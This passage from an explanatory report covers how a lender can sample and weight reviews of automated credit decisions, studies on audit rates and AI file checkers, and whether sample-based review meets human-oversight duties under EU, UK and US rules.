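Deciding flagged cases, measuring error rates and comparing groups all use the same reviewers' time. Suppose the invented lender's staff review all 1,000 flagged cases, 300 random automated approvals and 300 random automated rejections in one month. At €20 a file, the 1,600 reviews cost €32,000. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for reviewers who make no mistakes.

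### Combining the two queues

If the samples turn out as expected, reviewers find 200 errors in the flagged queue, 3 among the approvals and 9 among the rejections. Dividing the 212 errors by the 1,600 files gives an error rate of 13.25%, almost four times the true rate. The result is too high because flagged cases, which have a higher error rate, make up 62.5% of the files reviewed but only 10% of applications.

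The lender corrects this by weighting each file by the inverse of its chance of selection. An approval had a one in 20 chance of selection, so each approval in the sample counts as 20 approvals.

| Decisions | Number | Reviewed | Errors found | Weight per file | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged cases | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Automated approvals | 6,000 | 300 | 3 | 20 | 60 |
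| Automated rejections | 3,000 | 300 | 9 | 10 | 90 |
| All applications | 10,000 | 1,600 | 212 | | 350 |

The estimate is 350 errors in 10,000 applications, or 3.5%. Statisticians call this method inverse-probability weighting, because each weight is 1 divided by the chance of selection. The flagged queue adds no sampling error, since reviewers read all of it. The margin comes from the two random samples:

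1.96 × √(6,000² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 300 + 3,000² × 0.03 × 0.97 / 300) ≈ 89 errors

The lender can therefore report an error rate of 3.5%, plus or minus 0.9 percentage points. The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the counts. If reviewers had found five errors among the approvals instead of three, the estimated total would have risen from 350 errors to 390.

These 350 errors are the software's wrong decisions, including provisional ones on flagged cases. If reviewers correct the 200 flagged errors before those applicants get an answer, about 150 wrong decisions reach applicants, or 1.5% of applications.

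The same weights let the lender oversample group B. If it draws 150 rejections from each group, a group B file has a one in four chance of selection and a weight of 4, while a group A file has a weight of 16. A file a supervisor picks on a hunch has no known chance of selection, so the lender has to count it separately.

Tax authorities also have to choose between catching errors and measuring them. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used American tax records to simulate ways of choosing 600 returns a year for audit. Auditing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment would have recovered $43.6 million over nine years, compared with $12.7 million for random audits. But a model trained on those targeted audits gave an estimate of the average underpayment among all taxpayers that was off by 16.4%. Picking about a tenth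 of the returns at random reduced this bias to 6.1%.

The researchers also designed a method that gave riskier returns a higher chance of selection and weighted the results to correct for this. Audits chosen this way recovered $41.5 million. The resulting estimates had almost no bias, but they varied about twice as much as those from purely random audits. A lender could draw its sampled queue the same way if it recorded every file's chance of selection and kept that chance above zero.

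### Splitting the random reviews

To estimate total errors most precisely, the lender could instead divide its 600 random reviews among the strata in proportion to each stratum's size multiplied by its standard deviation, N × √(p(1 − p)). This rule, called Neyman allocation, gives more reviews to large strata and to those where results vary most. For the invented lender, the product is 597 for approvals and 512 for rejections, so approvals get 323 files and rejections get 277.

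The margin is still about 89 errors, so the gain is tiny. Splitting the sample by size alone, with 400 approvals and 200 rejections, would raise the margin only to 92. The lender can therefore choose the split for other reasons, such as comparing groups, without losing much precision.

The split matters more when there are many strata of very different sizes, such as bands of the software's confidence. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a language model's answers to multiple-choice questions. With 200 answers checked, taking equal numbers from each confidence band gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points in the estimated accuracy. Sampling in proportion to each band's size gave 2.46 points, and the best possible allocation gave 2.41. The model's confidence didn't need to be calibrated, because the researchers used it only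 to sort the answers.

Neyman's rule requires error rates that the lender doesn't yet know. Choi and colleagues suggest estimating them from a pilot of about ten files per stratum, with a small adjustment so that no estimate is zero. A stratum with no errors in ten files gets a provisional error rate of 0.5/11, or about 4.5%, so it still receives a share of the later reviews.

Using the software's own confidence in place of a pilot is riskier. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, did this for 19 question-answering systems, with 250 human checks each. Compared with a split by size, it reduced the mean squared error for 13 systems, in one case by half, but raised it for another by 72%. The automatic scores for one of that system's strata were close to 1, so the rule cut the stratum's checks from 25 to 5, although people had accepted only 77% of the answers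 there. The researchers recommend starting with a split by size.

A lender that also wants to give more reviews to the decisions that do the most harm when wrong can multiply each stratum's share by the cost of an error. If a wrongful approval costs €1,000 and a wrongful rejection €200, the 600 files are split into 512 approvals and 88 rejections. If the lender counts only €50 of lost profit for a wrongful rejection, it reviews 25 rejections a month, and reviewers will usually find at most one error among them.

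To prevent this, the lender can set a minimum sample size for each stratum. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), a paper on auditing dataset labels, weights strata by size and by uncertainty about the consequences of errors. It then mixes in some sampling by size alone, so that every stratum is still sampled.

### Deng's study of audit rates

None of these rules determines how many automated decisions to audit. The closest quantitative study, by Deng (August 2026), simulates audits in fraud screening rather than lending. Deng took public datasets with known outcomes, hid the outcomes and revealed only those that a random audit would have uncovered.

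In the study, software gives each transaction a fraud score. It approves transactions with low scores, blocks those with high scores and sends the rest to an analyst. Every transaction also has the same chance of a random audit. An audit adds a review only when the software would have decided the transaction, because an analyst would have reviewed the others anyway.

The audits determine how much the software may decide alone. For approvals, the rule works like this:

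1. Take a possible cut-off and collect the audit results that have arrived for transactions below it.
2. Calculate an upper limit on the fraud rate among those transactions.
3. Add an allowance for change, which is the fastest rise in the fraud rate that the firm assumes possible, multiplied by the average age of the results.
4. Automate these approvals only if the total is within the firm's risk limit, such as 2%.

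The software uses the highest cut-off that passes. If none passes, analysts decide every case the software would have approved. Deng's rule stops automation unless recent audits show that errors are rare, whereas acceptance sampling lets it continue until a sample contains too many errors.

The allowance in step 3 is necessary because past audits alone can't establish the current risk. Deng proves this by comparing two situations with identical records up to today, including the same transactions, scores and audit results. Every transaction the software approves today is genuine in one situation and fraudulent in the other. Today's outcomes haven't arrived yet, so any method that relies on the records will approve the same transactions in both situations. It therefore can't guarantee a low fraud rate without an assumption about how fast the rate can change. The firm has to choose that assumption,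 because stable scores don't show that the fraud rate is stable.

One day of online payments illustrates the calculation. The rule had 6,643 audit results, on average 15 days old, including 85 frauds. The upper limit on the fraud rate was 1.906%, just under the 2% allowed. Deng made no allowance for change in this example, and allowing for a rise of even 0.01 percentage points a day would have made this cut-off fail. The software approved 2,777 payments, and analysts decided 490 and audited another 308. Of the approved payments, 41 (1.5%) turned out to be fraudulent.

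### Why the middle audit rate wins

For the online payments, with a three-day wait for results, an audit rate of 10% required the least human work. Deng reports the totals in the last column, and the other two columns can be calculated from those totals and the audit rate.

| Audit rate | Decided by analysts | Extra audits | All human reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23.2% | 3.8% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 14.7% | 8.5% | 23.2% |
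| 20% | 11.9% | 17.6% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 10.9% | 26.7% | 37.6% |

At an audit rate of 5%, the audits produced too little evidence to justify much automation, so analysts decided almost a quarter of the payments. Doubling the rate to 10% increased the extra audits by 4.7 points but reduced the share that analysts decided by 8.5 points. Doubling it again to 20% increased the extra audits by 9.1 points and reduced the analysts' share by only 2.8 points, because most of the payments that could be safely automated already were.

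A lender shouldn't copy the 10% rate. The data contained about 3,000 payments a day, so a 10% rate produced about 300 audits a day, half the number of random reviews the hypothetical lender does in a month. On two other datasets, of card payments and bitcoin transactions, 20% was the best rate when results arrived immediately.

The study also has less favourable results. On the card payments, a simpler policy with cut-offs fixed in advance automated 89% of transactions and stayed within the risk limit, while Deng's rule automated 67%. Automatic blocking, the nearest equivalent of an automated rejection, passed the test only on the bitcoin data. On synthetic applications for bank accounts, the dataset most like lending, a large allowance for change was supposed to stop all automation, but more than 99% of decisions stayed automated. The study didn't involve real analysts, so it doesn't show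 how well people would have reviewed the cases.

### Evidence that takes months to arrive

Even delays of hours or days mattered in these tests. With a 10% audit rate on the card payments, the rule could authorise automation 25.4% of the time when results were immediate, but only 2.9% of the time when they took seven hours. Lenders wait months or years to see whether a borrower repays.

Pooling several months of audits gives a lender a larger sample but older evidence. Deng puts the average age of the evidence at d + (W − 1)/2, where d is the delay and W is the number of periods pooled. Suppose the invented lender will automate approvals only if their error rate is below 2%. It reviews 300 approvals a month, 1% of them are errors, and each verdict takes a month. The table uses ordinary exact 95% intervals, which are less strict than the limits in the study.

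| Months pooled | Files | Upper limit on error rate | Average age | Largest monthly rise the lender can allow for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 2.9% | 1 month | None, the test fails |
| 3 | 900 | 1.9% | 2 months | 0.06 points |
| 6 | 1,800 | 1.6% | 3.5 months | 0.12 points |
| 12 | 3,600 | 1.4% | 6.5 months | 0.10 points |

Pooling six months of files works best of these four options. One month provides too few, and by 12 months the extra precision no longer makes up for the age of the evidence.

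The longer verdicts take, the smaller the rise a lender can allow for. Fannie Mae gives lenders 90 days to select, review and report on each month's loans. A delay that long would cut the largest rise that the hypothetical lender could allow for over six pooled months from 0.12 points a month to 0.08. If verdicts took a year, as they might if the lender waited for repayment records, it could allow for only about 0.035 points a month, even with the best choice of window. By comparison, the American car loans in Khoei's pandemic study deteriorated by whole percentage points.

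File reviews are therefore better suited to deciding whether automation should continue this month, although they can't test the cut-off itself.

### The case for spending everything on flagged cases

A manager could reasonably call the random reviews a waste. If each error does €400 of harm, reviewing a flagged case prevents €80 of harm on average, compared with €12 for a random rejection and €4 for a random approval. The month's 600 random reviews cost €12,000 and catch 12 errors, which prevents €4,800 of harm. Reviewers would find about 24 errors if they instead checked the 600 automated decisions with the lowest confidence scores.

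Evidence from hiring supports the manager. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranked automated decisions by an estimate of the bias in each one. Reviewing the top 5% found 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% for a random selection of the same size. The top 1% alone contained half of the harmed candidates, and the next 4% added only about five percentage points. The remaining 45% were spread among lower-ranked decisions.

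The value of random reviews depends on whether errors share a cause that the lender can fix. If misread foreign payslips cause all 90 wrongful rejections, as in the earlier example, nine of them should appear among the 300 sampled rejections, and a reviewer will probably notice the pattern. Fixing the payslip reader would save €36,000 a month, three times the cost of the random reviews. If the 150 unflagged errors were unrelated typing mistakes, random review would cost more than it saved, and the lender would be paying mainly to learn its error rate.

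The lender can't tell in advance which of these is true, so it could set the random sample first, at the smallest size that answers its question, and spend the remaining time on uncertain or suspicious cases. The lender needs 299 files per stratum to notice a 1% error rate. Cutting the sample below that to review more of those cases would find a few more errors this month but could leave a repeated fault in place for much longer.

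### AI checks on every file

Software can also take over part of the reviewing. Infrrd, a company that sells AI for mortgage audits, says its product lets the same staff review 30% of loans instead of 10%. In its example of 1,000 loans with a 3% defect rate, reviewers would find nine defects instead of three, and 21 would remain in unreviewed loans. The company suggests automated checks of all loans as a possible next step.

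American states can have staff check applications for food benefits before paying them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) uses a simulation to compare three ways of directing those checks: a statistical model that ranks cases by risk, an AI system that reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, and a combination of the two. The aim was to bring payment errors below 6% of benefits, the level at which states will have to share the cost.

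Of the 27 jurisdictions at or above that level, the combination brought 26 below it, risk ranking alone brought 25, and AI flags alone brought 19. Where both the combination and risk ranking succeeded, ranking alone typically took about seven times as much staff time. Nobody tested a real AI checker, so these results depend on the simulation's assumptions that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in a file, that 80% of its flags are right, and that staff can check a flag in half the time of an ordinary check.

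AI flags alone were not enough in some states because an AI system can't detect what the file doesn't contain, such as a job that the applicant never mentioned. Chohlas-Wood could include such errors because state auditors examine a random sample of cases every month and interview the households again. A lender's AI system would likewise miss a debt that the applicant didn't disclose.

If the invented lender used such a checker and it performed like the second model in the earlier example, reviewers could read the 300 decisions it disputed, 100 of them errors, and a random 300 of the 8,700 it passed. The same 600 human reviews would then find about 102 errors instead of 12.

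The random half of the reviews measures what the checker missed. If reviewers find two errors in it, each represents 29, which gives an estimate of 58 missed errors when the true number is 50. The exact 95% interval runs from about 7 to 208, so the lender would need several months of samples to know how many errors the checker misses.

An AI checker is less useful for measuring the error rate without a random sample. Choi and colleagues had eight language models judge one another's answers and calculated whether using a judge and correcting for its mistakes would take fewer human checks than ordinary random sampling. It would for only six of the 56 pairs of judge and judged model on a text test, and for none on a test with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it as the judge would have required four times as many human checks as random sampling.

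Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of a checker because most of the lender's automated decisions are right. A checker that passed every decision would be right 98.3% of the time but would find no errors. The useful measure is how much more often a checker objects to wrong decisions than to sound ones.

Mortgage lenders already have to test outside reviewers in a similar way. Fannie Mae requires a lender that hires a vendor to review its files to sample 10% of the vendor's work each month for missed or incorrect findings. When people review an AI checker's work, their sample should include files it passed, and they shouldn't see its verdict before reaching their own. They should also use evidence that the checker didn't have, for example by phoning an employer.

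### What a finding should trigger

When reviewers find an error, they should first correct that case, but the error still counts towards the software's error rate. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* tells lenders to use the corrected data to decide again whether the loan qualifies, through its automated system or by hand, and to document the result. Some decisions will stand, because an applicant whose income was misread may still not qualify. After a wrongful approval, the lender may only be able to help the borrower with repayments.

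The lender then needs to look for similar cases. In the payslip example, reviewing all 450 rejections based on foreign payslips costs €9,000 and finds errors worth €36,000. The search should go back to the date the fault began, which may be months before anyone noticed it. An older HUD handbook required mortgage lenders to widen their reviews when they found fraud or a pattern of deficiencies, by opening more files and examining them in more depth. As with other targeted reviews, the lender should exclude the results from its estimated error rate.

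While engineers repair the fault, the lender can protect new applicants by flagging every rejection based on a foreign payslip for human review. A fifth of these rejections are wrong, far above the 5% error rate at which Chow's rule justifies a review. But this adds 450 cases to a flagged queue of 1,000, so the lender needs more staff or must take time from other reviews. It should also keep sampling the other automated rejections, because the new flag catches only the fault that reviewers already know about.

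Suspending automation is the most expensive response. If the lender stopped all automated rejections, reviewers would have 3,000 more files a month, at a cost of €60,000, and applicants would wait longer. The lender should normally suspend only the part that the fault affects, such as decisions that use one credit bureau's data. A wider suspension makes sense when the error rate is clearly too high and nobody can find the cause. If the fault began with a software update, the lender might also return to an earlier version.

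A lender that employs just enough reviewers for an average month can't suspend much automated decision-making. For the card payments in Deng's study, people reviewed 46% of transactions on average, but in at least 5% of the periods they had to review all of them. The lender should arrange extra reviewers in advance and decide which results will trigger a suspension and who can order one. When reviews reveal a trend, Fannie Mae requires a written plan that covers the root causes, the people responsible and a deadline for fixing the problem.

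Before the lender automates the affected decisions again, reviewers should check a new random sample of them from the repaired system. For foreign payslips, if reviewers found no errors in 59 files, the lender could be 95% confident that the error rate had fallen below the 5% threshold for review.

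## Whether checking a sample counts as human oversight in law

Some laws require a lender to have people oversee its software, while others entitle an applicant to have a person involved in the decision on their own application. A lender that checks a sample of its automated decisions and fixes the faults it finds may meet much of the oversight requirement, but this does not satisfy the right of an applicant whose file nobody opened.

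### The system and the single decision

A duty to oversee the system covers all the lender's decisions together. A regulator can check compliance by asking who monitors the software, what they have found and whether they could stop it. A right to human involvement belongs to each applicant individually, so the lender can't satisfy it by pointing to good results for other applicants.

Random samples can serve the duty for these reasons:

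1. To oversee a system, people must learn how it performs and be able to correct or stop it.
2. Competent reviewers who read a large enough random sample learn roughly how often the system is wrong and see its common faults.
3. If the lender gives someone the power to act on these findings, the sample is a means of overseeing the system.

They can't satisfy the right of an applicant outside the sample:

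1. An applicant has had human involvement only if a person with the power to change the outcome considered that applicant's case.
2. Reviewers in the sampled queue consider only the files that the lottery picks.
3. An applicant whom the lottery didn't pick has therefore had no human involvement.

The first premise of the second argument holds even though people wrote the lender's policy, chose its cut-offs and watch its error rate. A lender could say that this involves them in every decision, and in a sense it does. But the same is true of all lending software, so if it were enough, no credit decision would ever count as fully automated and the right would protect nobody. The lender might also say that random selection gave every applicant the same chance of a review, but the applicants who were not selected still had no review.

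*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) distinguishes control, which aims to prevent failures, from oversight, which often detects and remedies them afterwards. In those terms, the flagged queue is a form of control and the sampled queue is a form of oversight.

### A wrongly rejected applicant outside the sample

Suppose a nurse who earns €2,600 a month applies to the invented lender for the €10,000 car loan. The payslip is in a foreign format, and the software misreads the income as €1,600 and rejects the application with high confidence, although a full and fair review would approve it.

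The nurse is one of the month's 90 wrongly rejected applicants. The lender reviews 300 of its 3,000 automated rejections, so its sample will include about nine of the 90 and miss the other 81, including the nurse. From those nine, the lender may correctly estimate that about 3% of its rejections are wrong, but the nurse still has no loan. Even if the lender reviewed 2,700 rejections, it would miss about nine wrongly rejected applicants. To reach them all, it would have to review every rejection, which would no longer be sampling.

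The sample might help the nurse indirectly. If the payslip fault is common enough for reviewers to notice, and the lender chooses to reopen all 450 rejections that involved such payslips, a person will read the nurse's file. An applicant with a one-off typing error would get no such help.

The lender can reach the nurse more reliably by reviewing any rejection on request. Suppose 20% of wrongly rejected applicants and 5% of other rejected applicants ask for a review. The lender would receive about 164 requests and correct 18 errors, at a cost of about €3,300 (€20 per review). The random sample would find about seven more errors among applicants who didn't ask. About 65 of the 90 would still be wrongly rejected, so the right to request a review doesn't make the sample redundant.

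Even applicants whose cases are sampled may not get everything they are legally entitled to. The reviewer usually works from a closed file after the applicant has received the decision, and never hears the applicant's side.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes software that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except software for detecting financial fraud. Article 14 governs the design of such systems. The provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to

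- understand its capacities and limits, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output "in any particular situation";
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 26 governs the deployer, in this case the lender. The lender must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in EU financial law. A lender that develops its own software has the provider's duties as well as the deployer's.

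Neither article requires a person to check every credit decision. The power to override the software in any particular situation requires only that someone be able to step in. Article 14 supports this reading because it sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must generally verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU lawmakers could have required a check of each credit decision too, but didn't. The European Commission's view that human intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable also supports this reading.

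A random sample fits the duty to detect anomalies particularly well because it can expose faults in decisions that the software rated as high-confidence. It would probably not be enough alone. If the invented lender's reviewers could only record the nurse's misread income for the monthly statistics, they would lack the authority that Article 26 requires. The lender would have a much better case if the reviewers could reopen the rejection and a named manager could halt automated rejections the same day.

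No court has ruled on this, because these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses on the same list. They will cover a system already in use on that date only if its design later changes significantly.

The Act also excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, according to its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles. Many of the German banks HIIG studied use such rules, so parts of their lending may fall outside the Act, though data protection law does not exclude such systems.

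### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives a person the right not to be subject to an individual decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. One example in the regulation's recitals is the "automatic refusal of an online credit application".

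As an exception to this right, a lender may automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if the applicant explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. When the lender relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The nurse could use these rights to send the lender a translated payslip and have a person look at the file again.

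Article 22 applies to each decision separately, so the lender cannot avoid it by arguing that its process is only partly automated because people review a tenth of its rejections. Nobody took part in the decision on the nurse's application, even if people reviewed other files. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities add that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. When an applicant asks for a review, the reviewer should assess all the relevant data, including anything new that the applicant provides.

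The Court of Justice of the European Union extended this protection in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor SCHUFA score. The applicant asked SCHUFA for information about the data behind the score and asked it to delete some entries that were allegedly wrong. SCHUFA explained in general terms how it calculated scores but treated the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

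The Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the credit bureau would owe applicants no explanation under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender would know too little about how the bureau had calculated the score to give one.

The judgment also matters for the flagged queue, because if reviewers at the invented lender almost always follow a bureau's score, the score may count as an automated decision even though a person signs off each case. The Court was dealing with a bureau and a separate lender, so applying its reasoning to the lender's own score is an inference. A reviewer who reads the documents and often departs from the score would give the lender a stronger defence than one who clicks "agree" 1,000 times a month.

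The GDPR also contains something close to a system-level duty. Under Recital 71, which mentions credit applications, firms should use appropriate statistical procedures and take measures to correct inaccuracies and minimise the risk of errors. Checking a random sample of decisions is a natural way to find out whether those measures work, but it supplements an applicant's right to human review and can't replace it.

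In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a lender could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The proposal kept the applicant's right to human intervention.

### The new EU rules on consumer credit

A newer law, the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, gives the nurse a clearer right to human intervention. The right applies whenever the lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person also took part, so applicants don't have to prove that nobody looked at their file. They can ask for an explanation, give their own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

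When a lender rejects an applicant based on automated processing, it must tell them about their right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. That notice could raise the number of requests well above the 164 in the example. EU countries had to apply their national versions of these rules from 20 November 2026. The rules cover most consumer loans up to €100,000, including the nurse's car loan, but not mortgages.

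For loans like these, the invented lender would need staff for at least three tasks: checking flagged cases, checking random samples and reviewing decisions on request. It shouldn't count the requested reviews towards the random sample, because applicants who ask for a review differ from those who don't.

### The United Kingdom after the 2025 Act

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026.

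Under the new rules, a British lender no longer has to fit a fully automated decision into a short list of exceptions, unless the decision relies on especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. The lender still needs a lawful basis for using personal data.

When the lender makes a significant decision by solely automated means, it must still give the applicant information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

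Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This wording is clearer about sampling than the EU text. A reviewer who opens a file weeks after the applicant has the answer had no part in the decision, so the nurse's rejection would be solely automated even if it had been picked for the random review sample.

The government can make regulations about which cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement, so the definition could change. Under current law, a British lender can automate more freely than before but must still be able to assign a person to any individual case.

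### American guidance for banks

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to give a rejected applicant its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The nurse might learn that the reason was "insufficient income", notice the mistake and call the lender, but federal law would not generally require the lender to have a person reconsider the decision. Federally insured home loans are an exception, because a senior member of staff must agree to each rejection.

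Bank supervisors address the system itself. On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which describes model validation. Model risk is the danger of relying on models that are wrong or that people misuse. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the revised guidance contains no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

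The agencies based the change on supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. The OCC (2026) also described the change as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and examine banks according to their risks.

The April guidance leaves out generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which can act by itself, because both are new and changing quickly. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework the agency issued to its examiners on 4 November, partly fills that gap. "Super intelligence" here is a 2026 executive order's term for what the law previously called artificial intelligence, together with its promise and advancing capabilities, and doesn't mean a machine that outperforms people.

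The invented lender's conventional scoring model comes under the April guidance, while its language model that reads payslips comes mainly under the November framework. A fixed policy rule, such as a minimum income, may fall outside both.

### What the November framework suggests

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework's provisions on human review. The framework keeps the usual distinction between a human in the loop and a human on the loop, and adds that the person on the loop needs the practical ability to intervene as well as the authority. A bank may choose between the two based on a decision's consequences, how easily the bank can reverse it, and the system's autonomy and caseload.

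A bank that makes 9,000 automated decisions a month could use this framework to justify a human on the loop for most of them. Reversibility would be a reason to do more checks before approvals than before rejections, since approvals are harder to undo. The consequences for the applicant could be a reason to check more rejections instead, because a rejected applicant may not know that anything went wrong. Under the framework, the bank and its examiners decide how to weigh these factors.

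The OCC suggests that banks monitor average performance as well as "low-frequency events that could cause material harm". Random samples measure averages well but are poor at finding rare events. The invented lender would have to review about 30,000 files, more than three months of automated decisions, for a 95% chance of seeing an error that affects one decision in 10,000. Alarms and targeted searches would work better for finding rare but serious faults.

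A bank may vary the range, rigour, frequency and independence of its testing according to how important the system's use is. For its more consequential or autonomous systems, it may also document and test how it would detect a failure, suspend the system and put things right for customers. A monthly sample could provide evidence of how the bank would detect a failure, but the bank would have to rehearse a suspension separately.

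This guidance uses "may" throughout. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) notes that the OCC doesn't expect banks to use the document to assess themselves. A bank would not breach the framework by never sampling its rejected loan applications.

Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now discuss AI in every routine examination, mainly to gather facts. But Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes new standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from concerns about process and documentation. Failing to sample rejections looks more like a process concern, and 90 wrongful rejections a month are unlikely to threaten a bank's finances.

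### Better Markets' criticism and the OCC's reasons

In August 2026, Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, addressed model fairness and explainability in its response to a request for information from Democrats on a House of Representatives committee (Better Markets, 2026). On 23 November, the group objected that the OCC's new framework does not address the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, and leaves banks to decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026).

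Phillip Basil of Better Markets also objected that the framework omits the principle that a bank's board and senior managers are ultimately responsible for its risks, and that it is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

The text partly supports the objection about categories. Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate risk category, and banks need not define how much AI risk they will accept, but another passage suggests that boards may define this. The objection about responsibility is also partly fair. The framework gives the board and senior managers a role, including naming accountable executives, but only as something a bank "may" do.

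In its framework, the OCC (2026) explains that AI can introduce or worsen risks that banks already manage, such as credit and compliance risks, so banks should handle AI within their existing systems. It wants controls to depend on the possible consequences of a failure, not on how sophisticated the technology is. It also argues that AI with adequate controls can lower costs, serve customers faster and more consistently, and widen access to financial services. The OCC plans to update the framework regularly because the technology changes quickly.

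The OCC chose flexible guidance for these reasons, but they don't resolve the complaint about applicants. A lending model can widen access on average and still make a confident mistake about the nurse. In a report earlier in November, Better Markets had asked for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models. An audit could include a random sample of rejections. An explanation would help the nurse spot the misread income, but someone at the bank would still need the power to correct it.

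### Regulators' doubts about human review

In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, had questioned whether putting a person in the process is much of a safeguard. They suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important.

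In June, *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) described a similar, growing concern among bankers about "automation complacency", in which workers stop noticing mistakes by software that is usually right. Experiments on reviewers give some support to both concerns. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* cites Koulu's (2020) warning that a human in the loop can become an "empty procedural shell".

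A defender of sampling can reply that it tests the system without relying on a person to catch every error. Suppose reviewers notice only 70% of errors. In the flagged queue, they would miss 60 of the month's 200 errors, and those applicants would get the wrong answer. In a sample of 300 rejections, they would notice about six of the nine errors. A lender that has measured how often its reviewers notice errors can correct for the misses and still estimate that there were about nine, though less precisely.

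This reply works only if the lender has measured how often its reviewers catch errors, for example by planting files with known errors. Reviewers may be more complacent about the sampled queue, where errors are rarer. If they stopped reading the payslips, the lender would estimate an error rate near zero and conclude that the system was working well.

Shankar, an individual who responded to an FSB consultation on AI, objects to one of the FSB's examples of a human on the loop, in which a person intervenes when the AI's outputs have low confidence. Shankar argues that oversight should be independent of the system it oversees. A low-confidence flag doesn't meet that standard because the software determines when a person is brought in, and it never flagged the nurse's application. Random sampling is independent of the software, at least in how it selects files.

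Accountability, which the officials preferred, also needs evidence of this kind, because a senior manager can't answer for the software's mistakes without knowing roughly how many there are. But accepting responsibility for a 3% error rate doesn't involve reviewing anyone's application. In the EU and the UK, the lender must also have someone ready to review the nurse's application when the nurse asks.
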